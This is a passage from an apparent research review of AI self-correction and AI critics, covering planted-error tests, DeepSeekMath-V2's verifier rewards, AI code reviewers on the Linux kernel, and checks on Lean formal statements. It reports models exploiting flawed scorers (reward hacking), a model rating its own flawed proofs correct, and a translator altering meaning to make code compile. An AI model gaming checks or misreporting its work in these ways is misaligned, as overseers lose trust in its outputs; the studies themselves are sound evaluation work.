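The blind spot is 0% if a model recovers from errors in its own text as often as from the same errors in a user's message, and 100% if it never recovers from errors in its own text. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models could often fix the same mistake when a user made it.

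Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut it by 76.0%, even though almost none of the examples were mathematical. Models with full reasoning training had little or no blind spot. Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 68.9% on the school mathematics problems, but a version fine-tuned on 600,000 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a slightly negative one, recovering from 91.6% of errors in its own text and 88.9% of errors in the user's.

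The errors in these tests were planted, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how many real errors a "Wait" would uncover. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's text. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They were able to catch at least that share of their real mistakes, but the rest may have been beyond their ability.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar experiment on AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and read messages from users and tools. The researchers put a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the agent's own reasoning. In some runs, they also repeated the statement word for word as a user message, a calculator result or a stored memory. They then asked the agent to audit its work, and counted a correction only if it explicitly rejected the statement.

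Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of 30 false statements in its own mathematical reasoning, but rejected 26 when the same statements appeared as memories. GPT-4o rejected 12 in its own reasoning and 27 when they appeared as user messages. Two reasoning models improved less. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected 23 of 30 in its own reasoning, and none of its gains was statistically significant.

Agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false statement, so changing the label increased reported errors more than it improved final answers. The increase still matters for a reviewer whose job is to report flaws. But every repeated statement in the main comparison was false, so the experiment measured recall but not the false-alarm rate. The FlipFlop experiment in 2023 showed that models also drop right answers when a user objects, so some of the gain may come from a general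 tendency to disagree with the latest message.

A fairly easy way to improve a model's review of a world model it wrote is to paste the text into a new conversation as if someone else had written it. Agents still need to check such text, though. By default, the agents in this study adopted a false statement from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed that resistance.

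### Grading the critic's own claims

A proof can't be scored by its final answer, because the conclusion is known in advance. A developer who wants to reward good proofs needs a critic to grade them, but the critic may report flaws that don't exist. CriticGPT's reward model addressed this only indirectly, by predicting which critiques contractors would prefer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to check whether the flaws a critic lists are real.

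They began with an ordinary learned verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a grade: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error. Mathematical experts had graded a sample of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier by how close it came:

grade reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

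This leaves a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false. A verifier that gives it 0 and complains about the perfectly good first step earns the full reward. So experts also graded a set of the verifier's critiques, and the team used them to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward became

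verifier's reward = format reward × grade reward × meta-verifier's score

where the format reward is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, a correct grade with an invented reason now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the critique 0.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also supplied the reward for writing the critiques, so part of the rise could be the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly. An expert count of invented flaws before and after training would have been better evidence that the critiques improved.

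The reward also doesn't require a complete list of flaws. A verifier that finds one fatal flaw and misses three others can still earn full marks, since one is enough to justify a grade of 0. That suits proof grading, but a reviewer of formal world models needs to find all the bad rules, because repairing only the reported one would leave the other three in place.

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. When they had simply prompted it to do both, it tended to call its proofs correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they made honest self-assessment part of the reward, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the assessment. The second part combines the closeness of the model's own grade to the verifier's with the meta-verifier's score. Assuming the right layout and a good critique wherever the model admits a flaw, the formula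 gives:

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's grade for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best.

As the proofs improved, experts needed longer to grade them, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported flaws were real. A proof got a low grade if the vote upheld enough critiques giving that grade, and a 1 if no critique reported a real flaw. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say quality checks showed good agreement with experts but give no figure.

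The finished model, DeepSeekMath-V2, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four problems and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both are gold-medal scores. It earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. The team's experts marked the proofs, and the paper doesn't mention official grading.

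To reach these scores, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed them all. On the other problems, it usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that training can produce useful self-criticism in an area where experts can say what a valid proof is.

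### When the scorer can be fooled

A model that trains against an imperfect critic can learn the critic's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that the damage depends less on how often the scorer errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. For random errors they use a simple measure of the remaining signal:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

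Learning slows as J falls towards zero, and in theory it reverses below zero. Models can still learn when many of the rewards are wrong. In one cited experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which puts J at 0.2, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors.

Predictable errors in the checker are much worse. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound checker. In a third case, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and about 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

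If a critic of formal world models reliably overlooks missing rules, a model trained to write world models that pass the critic's review might learn to leave out whatever is hard to get right.

### Rewriting without a score

Most written claims have no answer key, so one model usually checks another's text against a trusted document instead. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed such a system's objections by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and compared them with five passages from European cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote whatever the smaller model had refuted, up to three times. The study tested four ways of finding the passages and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final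 answers.

In the first pass the verifier refuted claims 606 times. In 284 cases the claim was a real hallucination, and in 235 the verifier was wrong because the claim agreed with the guidelines. In the other 87, the claim matched a different medical source or another version of the guidelines. The verifier's precision was therefore about 47%.

Many of the 606 repeated the same claim, so the team grouped them and followed each distinct claim to the end. The table leaves out claims that matched another source or version.

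| What happened to the claim | Real hallucinations (59) | Correct claims wrongly refuted (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Survived in a weaker form | 8 | 17 |
| Became an error through rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Differed between runs | 2 | 5 |

When the verifier wrongly refuted a correct claim, GPT-5.4 introduced an error one time in five while trying to fix it. Unlike the untrained models of 2023, this loop did more good than harm, correcting 38 hallucinations and damaging 19 correct claims. GPT-5.4 rewrote only the claims the verifier had flagged, and nearly half of those were wrong, so it had fewer correct claims to damage for each wrong one.

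Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error, and that rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors in them. But this count covers only claims that the verifier still refuted after rewriting. To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, which gave an estimated error rate of 3.2%. At that rate, about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, more than the 284 the verifier caught, for a recall of about 39%. The 95% interval for the missed errors is wide, from 95 to 963, so recall could be anywhere between 23% and 75%.

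The labels also have weaknesses. A single doctor confirmed the hallucinations, and when GPT-5.4 judged the same claims as a second verifier, it also refuted 113 of the 235 that the audit had called correct. Either both models misread the guidelines in the same way or some of the audit's labels are wrong. A stronger verifier might have done better than GPT-4.1-mini, but any false alarm it raised could still prompt a harmful rewrite.

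### What survives of the 2023 finding

SCoRe is a counterexample to the broad claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning, and reasoning models now correct some mistakes before they answer. But asking a model to look again, with no new information and no training in revision, still tends to lower accuracy. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems, five models answering without a reasoning mode improved 233 answers by revising them and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the break-even condition predicts.

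Training also doesn't remove a model's difficulty in judging its own finished work. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged 44.1% of the examples of another model's flawed reasoning but only 17.3% of its own. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets contain different mistakes and the other model's may have been more obvious. A reasoning model has also already checked its steps once, so the mistakes left in its final answer are the ones it failed to catch.

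A model may improve its answers without getting better at judging them. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) told small models to avoid stereotypes and toxic language, and the models' answers improved. But when they showed a model two of its own responses and asked which was less toxic, it chose correctly less often than it had revised successfully. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction, much as it came from the better first prompt when Huang and colleagues reran *Self-Refine*.

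Even after reasoning training, a language model is therefore a poor final reviewer of a formal world model it has just written. It may catch some mistakes as it writes and a few more in a fresh conversation, but finding the rest still requires external feedback. A person should check each objection before the model rewrites a rule.

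## 2025–2026: AI reviewers on real software

On most large software projects, other people comment on a proposed change, and the developer answers each comment or fixes the problem before the change goes in. Language models now write some of those comments, so developers have to decide which are valid. One of the best-documented AI reviewers checks changes to the Linux kernel. It found about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed, but experienced kernel developers disagree widely about how many of its comments are valid.

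### Reading the repository

CriticGPT read one short program at a time. A change to a large project arrives as a diff, a list of the lines it removes and adds, and many bugs aren't visible in the diff alone. A changed function can work correctly and still break code in another file that relied on its old behaviour. Newer reviewers therefore search the rest of the repository, and some, including OpenAI's Codex reviewer, also run programs.

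*OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a reviewer of this kind that Alibaba has released as open source:

1. Fixed rules choose which files to review and what to look for in each, so the same change always gets the same treatment.
2. A separate agent reviews each file, using a small set of search tools to look up related code elsewhere in the repository.
3. Another model tries to disprove each comment. It sees only the diff, without the first model's notes, and it can delete comments but not write them.

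The tool was tested on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. With Claude Opus 4.6, its F1 score (combining precision and recall) was 25.1%. The same model scored 11.6% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, so the gain came from the tool's design. The tool's makers ran this test themselves. A score of 25% is still low, though gaps in the experts' list of comments may explain part of that.

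### Replaying old changes

Recall is hard to measure on real changes because nobody knows how many bugs a change contains. Evaluators usually instead take a bug that was later fixed, find the change that introduced it, and show the reviewer the original version of that change. They count a catch if the reviewer's comments describe the bug.

Replay tests use real bugs that somebody cared enough to fix, which is a big advantage over planted bugs. But they leave out any bug that human reviewers caught before the change was merged or that nobody has found yet. They also measure false alarms poorly, because every change in the test is flawed and most comments will concern something other than the known bug.

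Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built the *CR-Bench* replay test from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues and their fixes. They traced the lines each fix removed to the earlier pull request that had added them, and dropped the bug if there was more than one such pull request. A language model then judged whether a more careful review could have prevented the bug. This left 584 bugs, or 174 in a smaller set that the researchers also checked by hand.

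Tracing removed lines probably makes omissions rarer in the test than in real software. When a fix only adds a missing check, it removes no lines to trace, so a procedure like this one would drop the bug. The door model's missing key is that kind of flaw. The question put to the language model also counted as preventable any bug that an earlier change had introduced, so some of the bugs may have been practically impossible to spot at review.

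Pereira and colleagues tested two reviewers, neither of which searched the repository. One read the diff and the description of the change, then wrote its comments in a single pass. The other used a version of Reflexion, which prompted it to recheck the code for missed bugs and refine its comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise, which included both false and insignificant comments.

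| Reviewer | Known bugs found, of 174 | Comments that hit the known bug | Comments judged noise | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, GPT-5.2 | 47 (27.0%) | 3.6% | 16.4% | 5.11 |
| Single pass, GPT-5-mini | 32 (18.4%) | 3.5% | 25.7% | 2.89 |
| Reflexion, GPT-5.2 | 57 (32.8%) | 5.1% | 33.9% | 1.95 |
| Reflexion, GPT-5-mini | 48 (27.6%) | 3.2% | 52.3% | 0.91 |

The third column is what Pereira and colleagues call precision. It is very low because even a correct comment about any other problem counts against it. Counting valid suggestions as well gives 83.6% for GPT-5.2 in a single pass, but some of those suggestions are about style. The share of comments that report a real flaw is somewhere between these two figures, and the test doesn't show where.

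Dividing the bugs found by this precision gives the number of comments. GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,320 comments in a single pass, or seven or eight per pull request, and about 216 of them were noise. With Reflexion, it wrote fewer comments overall but found ten more bugs and wrote about 160 more noise comments. GPT-5-mini found 16 more bugs with Reflexion and wrote about 550 more noise comments. Ten bugs out of 174 could be partly luck, but the increase in noise is far too large for that.

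Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model failed to conclude that there was nothing more to find. The self-correction prompts of 2023 had a similar effect. A reviewer of formal world models that keeps asking "what else is wrong?" will probably show a similar pattern, with each extra flaw it finds bringing more false alarms than the last.

Recall was higher for severe bugs than for minor ones. None of the four reviewers found any of the memory bugs. Pereira and colleagues say that memory bugs usually show up only when a program runs, and suggest that the reviewers missed some other bugs because the diff lacked the context needed to see them.

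### Comments with nothing behind them

Some AI review comments describe problems in code that the change doesn't contain. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted such comments at the software company Atlassian, where more than 4,000 engineers have used an AI reviewer. In their example, a change makes a program fetch a user's record in the background instead of waiting for it. The reviewer warns about SQL injection, a weakness in how programs build database queries, but the change doesn't touch any query.

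The study splits each comment into separate claims and counts the comment as hallucinated if even one claim is not fully supported by the diff. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder wrote 143 comments on 97 pull requests. Two researchers labelled the comments independently, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 32 of the 143 (22%) to be hallucinated.

The 22% is a share of comments, so it limits precision but doesn't measure how many sound changes drew a false comment. It could also understate or overstate the share of wrong comments, because a grounded comment can still be trivial, and a true comment counts as hallucinated if it relies on code outside the diff. That definition suits a reviewer that sees only the diff, but if a reviewer also searches the repository, it would penalise the findings that make searching worthwhile.

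Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then tested whether another model could filter out the hallucinations. The best version, Gemini 3 with a prompt that made it argue both for and against each comment, scored 0.85 on precision, recall and F1. These scores seem to be averages over hallucinated and sound comments. That makes 0.85 less impressive than it looks, because a filter that let every comment through would have been right on 78% of them.

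A second test compared the filters with developers' reactions to 557 comments, of which 370 (66%) had received a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. Among the comments that passed, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, depending on the filter, an improvement of at most six points. The filters also rejected 35% to 47% of the comments that developers liked. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe the filters as well aligned with developers' preferences, which seems too generous. However, developers can dislike a comment for reasons other than hallucination, so this test may underestimate the filters.

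### Half of the bugs that people missed

The Linux kernel provides a much larger replay test. Its developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where other developers comment on them. Maintainers of each part of the kernel, or subsystem, decide which patches to accept. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer that reads every patch sent to the main list and several others. Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. Sashiko mostly uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

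The documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists eleven stages in a review. The first considers the purpose of the patch. The second compares the code with the patch's description and looks for missing pieces, which is one of the few ways to catch an omission. Five more stages look for particular kinds of error, such as locking or memory mistakes. The system then merges duplicate concerns, drops any that fail a check against the code, estimates the severity of the rest, and writes an email.

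When developers fix a kernel bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line naming the patch that introduced it. Gushchin took 1,000 recent fixes with this line and ran Sashiko on the patches they named. It found 53% of the bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He attributes the increase to better models, better prompts and changes to the review process. Because a person writes the "Fixes:" line, this test can include bugs fixed only by adding code.

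Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, but they score zero by construction because the sample excludes any bug a reviewer caught. The documentation concludes that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above human level, but a fair comparison would also count the bugs that people catch and Sashiko misses, which this test can't measure. The test does show that Sashiko adds a lot to human review.

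The 53% is much higher than GPT-5.2's 27% to 33% on CR-Bench. Sashiko's access to surrounding code probably helps, but the bugs, models and scoring all differ, so the comparison can't show how much. Some kernel bugs, such as obscure build failures, are nearly impossible to see by reading the code, so Gushchin argues that 100% is out of reach.

If a critic reviewing a formal world model had 53% recall and its misses were independent, it would find all five wrong rules in the earlier 100-rule example only about 4% of the time.

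Gushchin could not measure false alarms the same way. He wrote that Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicks. Based on a limited number of manual checks, the documentation puts false alarms "well within 20% range" and calls most of them a grey area. Measuring the rate properly requires patches known to be sound, and Gushchin asked for a vetted set of perfect ones. Lorenzo Stoakes, a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, doubted that any existed. Anyone who wanted flawless world models to test critics on would face the same difficulty.

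### Three ways to count a hit

Stoakes was the most persistent critic of how the kernel used Sashiko, although he liked the tool. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, Stoakes (2026) thanked Gushchin and said he was going to fix bugs that Sashiko had reported in his own patches. He also found Sashiko noisier than a simpler set-up in which Claude used prompts by another developer, Chris Mason. In an exchange that Stoakes quotes, Gushchin replied that Mason's prompts had been heavily biased towards avoiding false positives and that Claude missed real issues as a result.

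The argument began when Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches go in, said he would not accept patches until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko. To defend this, he searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and counted the authors' replies. In 22 cases the author said changes were needed, in two the author said none were, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. He called this a really high hit rate.

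Stoakes disputed the arithmetic. The result depends on what goes in the denominator:

- Counting only the clear answers, 22 of 24 reviews (92%) led to a change.
- Counting the unclear reply and ten missing replies as failures, as Stoakes did, gives 22 of 35 (63%).
- With fifteen missing replies, it is 22 of 40 (55%).

Stoakes also objected that a review counts as a hit if even one of its comments is right. Authors have to deal with each comment, and in his experience about half were valid.

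The two sides' figures are compatible. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, extracted 466 comments from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. If each comment independently has a 50% chance of being valid, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid comment, and a review with three has an 88% chance. Morton's count is therefore roughly what one would expect if half of Sashiko's comments were wrong. The independence assumption is crude, and patch authors may have agreed to changes partly because Morton could refuse their patches. Still, the per-comment figure is the better measure of the work Sashiko creates, while the per-review figure better shows how often its reviews are worth reading.

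### How much noise is worth it

Most of the remaining disagreement was about the burden on developers. Gushchin told his colleagues he would find a system attractive if it found every bug with a false-positive rate of, say, 20%, meaning the share of its comments that are wrong (one minus precision). He agreed that nobody should have to address every comment from a language model, but thought it reasonable to require answers to the critical and high-severity ones.

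Stoakes answered that the tool was very far from that system, and that the people who decide on patches would bear the burden of the difference. He argued that a human reviewer who raises poor objections usually improves, while Sashiko can keep raising them indefinitely. Some of its reports are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they are right. He also worried about newcomers who repeatedly rewrite a patch to satisfy hallucinated complaints. He wanted the sub-maintainers to use Sashiko as a tool, and to check its most serious reports only when that would not take long.

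In the thread *mm/huge_memory* (2026), Morton proposed that authors read the AI review a day after posting and revise their patches before he looked at them. That would move much of the sorting from maintainers to authors. In April a graphics developer told him that about half of Sashiko's points were right in his area, and that even the wrong ones were useful because they made him question his assumptions. Morton (2026) replied that keeping bugs out of Linux mattered so much that he would be happy with "a lot less than 50%".

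Makers of commercial tools have usually accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, as OpenAI did with its Codex reviewer. In a discussion on LWN, a news site about Linux, a reader cited the developers of Coverity, a program that searches code for errors without running it. They considered a false-positive rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. When they had to choose, they preferred fewer false alarms to finding more bugs, because they had found that people who see a few silly reports stop reading the good ones. In the same thread, pbonzini (2026, *Everyone insane or what?*) argued that a higher rate is acceptable for a tool with a deeper understanding of the code. The AI reviewer Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one set of his patches.

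Another LWN reader, iabervon, replying to Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, worried that developers might add bugs while responding to convincing false alarms. If they added more bugs than they fixed, the review would make the code worse. Paf thought this worry was overblown because he had not yet seen Sashiko insist on a bug that wasn't there.

A rough calculation shows when iabervon's worry would come true, assuming that developers fix every real bug the critic reports and that new bugs are as bad as old ones. If half of the comments are valid, there is one false alarm for each real bug, so the benefit disappears only if nearly every false alarm causes a new bug. If only 10% to 20% are valid, there are four to nine false alarms for each real bug, and review does net harm if more than 11% to 25% of them lead to new bugs. In the medical question-answering system described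 earlier, the model introduced an error after 20% of false objections, which is within that range. Kernel developers can refuse a bad suggestion, so their rate is presumably much lower.

### Bugs that belong to someone else

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* tested two other explanations for the maintainers' frustration. One was that Sashiko repeats the same complaint on every patch that touches a known problem. In 16 subsystems with at least five reviewed patches each, the analysis found only one pair of findings similar enough to count as duplicates, and both came from similar patches by the same author.

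The other explanation was that Sashiko tells authors about bugs they didn't write, since it reads the surrounding code as well as the patch. It explicitly labeled about 9% of its findings this way, with phrases such as "not introduced by this patch". These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average and more than three quarters in a few cases.

Correct reports of old bugs don't fit the usual scoring categories. They are neither false alarms nor nitpicks, but they are unwelcome to an author who only wanted to change a few lines nearby. Morton noticed a few replies in which authors said that their patch was fine but other code needed fixing, and neither he nor Stoakes counted these cases as hits.

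The analysis sorted findings by matching phrases, so its proportions are approximate, and it did not check whether any of the findings were true. Its results are probably still good news for the review of formal world models, because someone relying on a proof benefits as much from finding an old flaw as a new one. About 12% of findings concerned how a patch interacts with existing code, and these needed the longest explanations. Such findings would matter for world models too, because a rule that is sensible alone can be wrong in combination with another.

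### Ten per cent or ninety

In May, developers disagreed more widely about Sashiko's precision. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated that roughly 80% to 90% of its reports were false positives. Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, replied that roughly 80% to 90% of the reports he had seen were true, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones.

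Neither man published a count, so both figures are impressions, though both could be honest. The quality of Sashiko's prompts varies by subsystem, as Gushchin said when he announced it, and maintainers disagree about which problems are worth raising. Gushchin also told Stoakes that a practice accepted in one subsystem can be a bad one in another. A single precision figure for the whole kernel would hide these differences. Anyone who wants to use a critic on formal world models should therefore measure its precision on the kind of model in question, and the people who will have to act on its comments should do the scoring.

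The developers of ext4, a Linux kernel file system, first had the AI reviewer Sashiko send its reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer. According to Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, people were satisfied after this trial that the false-positive rate was low enough, and the developers decided to ask for the reviews on their public list. Tso says each subsystem is making its own decision, as the kernel has done with other automated tools.

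Kozlowski objected mainly to the bot's approvals. Sashiko had added a "Reviewed-by" line to a patch, which is how a reviewer vouches that no serious problems remain. Kozlowski argued that under the kernel's written policy only a person can make such a statement. Roeck wanted to see an explicit rule before he accepted that. Laurent Pinchart, a third developer, compared the bot with junior reviewers, whose early approvals are also worth little but who learn from the replies they get.

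Sashiko's recall supports Kozlowski's caution, whatever the policy means. By Bayes' rule, a clean review multiplies the odds that a patch is flawed by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate). With a recall of 53%, that factor is at least 0.47, because the denominator can't exceed 1. A clean report from Sashiko therefore cuts the odds of a bug like those in Gushchin's test by about half at best, and by less if it also flags many sound patches.

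## 2025–2026: AI review of formal statements and program specifications

In Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs, a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. It doesn't check that the theorem is the one its author meant, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models on that comparison. In one October 2026 test, GPT-5.5 caught 90% of the wrong statements and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 75%. Software that evaluates formulas and looks for contradictions found some errors that every model had missed.

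### Proved, but not what was meant

Language models often write formal statements that don't match the intended meaning. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% of all 227 were faithful to the original, so about a third of the accepted translations meant something else.

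A finished proof is also weak evidence that a formal statement is faithful, because a mistranslated problem can be easier to prove than the real one. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote formal statements of competition problems and a small model tried to prove them. On MATH-500, an automatic check flagged about 10% of the proved statements as unfaithful. On the harder 2025 AIME, an American school contest, the small model proved only 9.3% of the statements, and the check flagged seven in eight of those. The AIME figure comes from only a handful of statements, but it suggests that when formal statements of hard problems are proved, mistranslation is often the reason.

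Feedback from Lean can even make a translation less faithful to its source. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the step would not compile as written. The system kept revising the translation until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

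### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on 471 statements

Mei and Douglas are translating the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, an online handbook of formulas, into Lean. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), they use this work to build a test of 471 statements, 182 labelled correct and 289 labelled wrong. They made 160 of the wrong statements by deliberately introducing an error, such as a changed index or a dropped condition, and took another 100 from the project's log of corrected errors. Most of the remaining 29 are older errors and misprints in the handbook itself.

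GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 each compared the Lean statement with the original and gave a verdict. The table also includes the team's own combination of checks and LeanScorer, which uses GPT-5.5 to judge each component of a statement separately.

| Reviewer | Wrong statements passed, of 289 | Recall | Correct statements flagged, of 182 | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 90% | 32 (17.6%) | 15.7% |
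| Opus 4.6 | 72 | 75% | 22 (12.1%) | 31.0% |
| LeanScorer | 10 | 97% | 99 (54.4%) | 10.8% |
| Combined checks | 5 | 98% | 82 (45.1%) | 4.8% |

Recall was similar on two sets that other groups had built, at 87% to 91% for GPT-5.5 and 77% to 78% for Opus 4.6.

Both models did much better on planted errors than on the others, which the overall figures don't show. The paper's breakdown implies that GPT-5.5 caught 155 of the 160 planted errors (97%) but only 106 of the other 129 (82%), and that Opus 4.6 caught 148 (93%) and 69 (53%). The errors that arose in real work are the better guide to what a critic would miss in a new formal model. But mechanical checks had found 76 of the 100 logged errors, so the log may over-represent errors that are hard to see by reading, and the sample may exaggerate the difference.

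Recall also fell when the models reviewed many statements at once. GPT-5.5 missed 28 wrong statements when it received one statement per request and 45 when it received 16. Opus 4.6 missed 72 and 88. A critic of a long world model should probably review one rule at a time.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

The team's combination flags a statement if any of its parts objects.

- **Semantic check.** GPT-5.5 compares the Lean statement with the original. Separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and GPT-5.5 compares that translation with the original.
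- **Numerical check.** A program converts the Lean formula into Python, picks points where the formula should hold, and evaluates it there. One formula in the handbook is Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), where Γ is the gamma function. At s = ½ both sides equal π, so a translation that had lost a minus sign would give two different numbers.
- **Contradiction check.** Another program tests whether a trivial proof is enough, and whether a finished proof still works after the conclusion is replaced by a meaningless placeholder. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since contradictory assumptions prove anything.

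The drop from 28 misses to 5 can't be credited to the mechanical checks alone, because the back-translation is also new. The test also favours the combination, since the same kinds of check had found most of the logged errors. The gains were smaller on the two outside sets. Misses fell from 10 to 3 of the 106 wrong statements in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which has graduate-level problems, and from 26 to 14 of the 204 in ProofNet, which has undergraduate ones.

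The numerical check was seldom wrong. It flagged 85 statements in ProofNet, all of them labelled incorrect. In *Beyond Compilation* it flagged 76, including 41 that were labelled correct, and expert review found a real defect in all 41. Its recall is much lower. It caught only 85 of the 204 incorrect statements in ProofNet (42%). It can't evaluate definitions, limits or infinite sums, and random points seldom include the one value where a formula fails. It was also the most expensive part, costing about 20 cents and taking about 77 seconds per statement, compared with 4 cents and 14 seconds for a verdict from GPT-5.5.

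The combination's false-alarm rate of 45.1% may be overstated, because some of the flagged statements may really be defective. Mei and Douglas had experts review flagged statements in three other collections. In *Beyond Compilation*, where another language model had supplied the "correct" labels, the experts found 61 real defects and 35 false alarms among the flagged statements labelled correct. If the rest of the statements labelled correct are sound, the false-alarm rate there is about 19%, half the 38.4% that the labels give. In RLM25, which collects statements from six research projects, 205 flags marked real defects and 149 were false alarms. ProofNet's labels were much more accurate, with 2 real defects and 19 false alarms.

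The 471 handbook statements did not get the same review, so nobody knows how far their rates are overstated. Seven of GPT-5.5's 32 false alarms were on statements that correct a misprint. It flagged all seven such statements, presumably because the corrected formula no longer matches the printed one. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on whether the critic is supposed to compare the statement with the source or judge whether it is true.

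If the rates are taken at face value, a pass from GPT-5.5 divides the odds that a statement is wrong by about 8.5, a pass from Opus 4.6 by 3.5, and a pass from the combined checks by about 32. The checks also produce a long list of flags, but the team considers this acceptable because an auditing agent fixes the simple ones and people look only at the rest.

### Zeros in an impossible order

One error the models missed concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. The handbook lists the zeros of C at complex numbers x + iy, with x and y both positive, in order of increasing distance from the origin, and gives a formula for where the distant ones lie. The Lean version assumed a list of all these zeros in order of increasing real part, x.

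The zeros can't be listed in order of increasing real part, because there is no smallest real part to start from. If x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix. The handbook's formula puts the hundredth zero near 20 + 0.07i, so there is another near 0.07 + 20i, and zeros further out have mirror images with even smaller real parts.

The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and the proof that Lean accepted would have proved any other conclusion too. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, LeanScorer and the back-translation all passed the statement, and only the contradiction check flagged it. This demonstrates the check but does not test it independently, because the team built it after someone reading the proof had noticed this contradiction.

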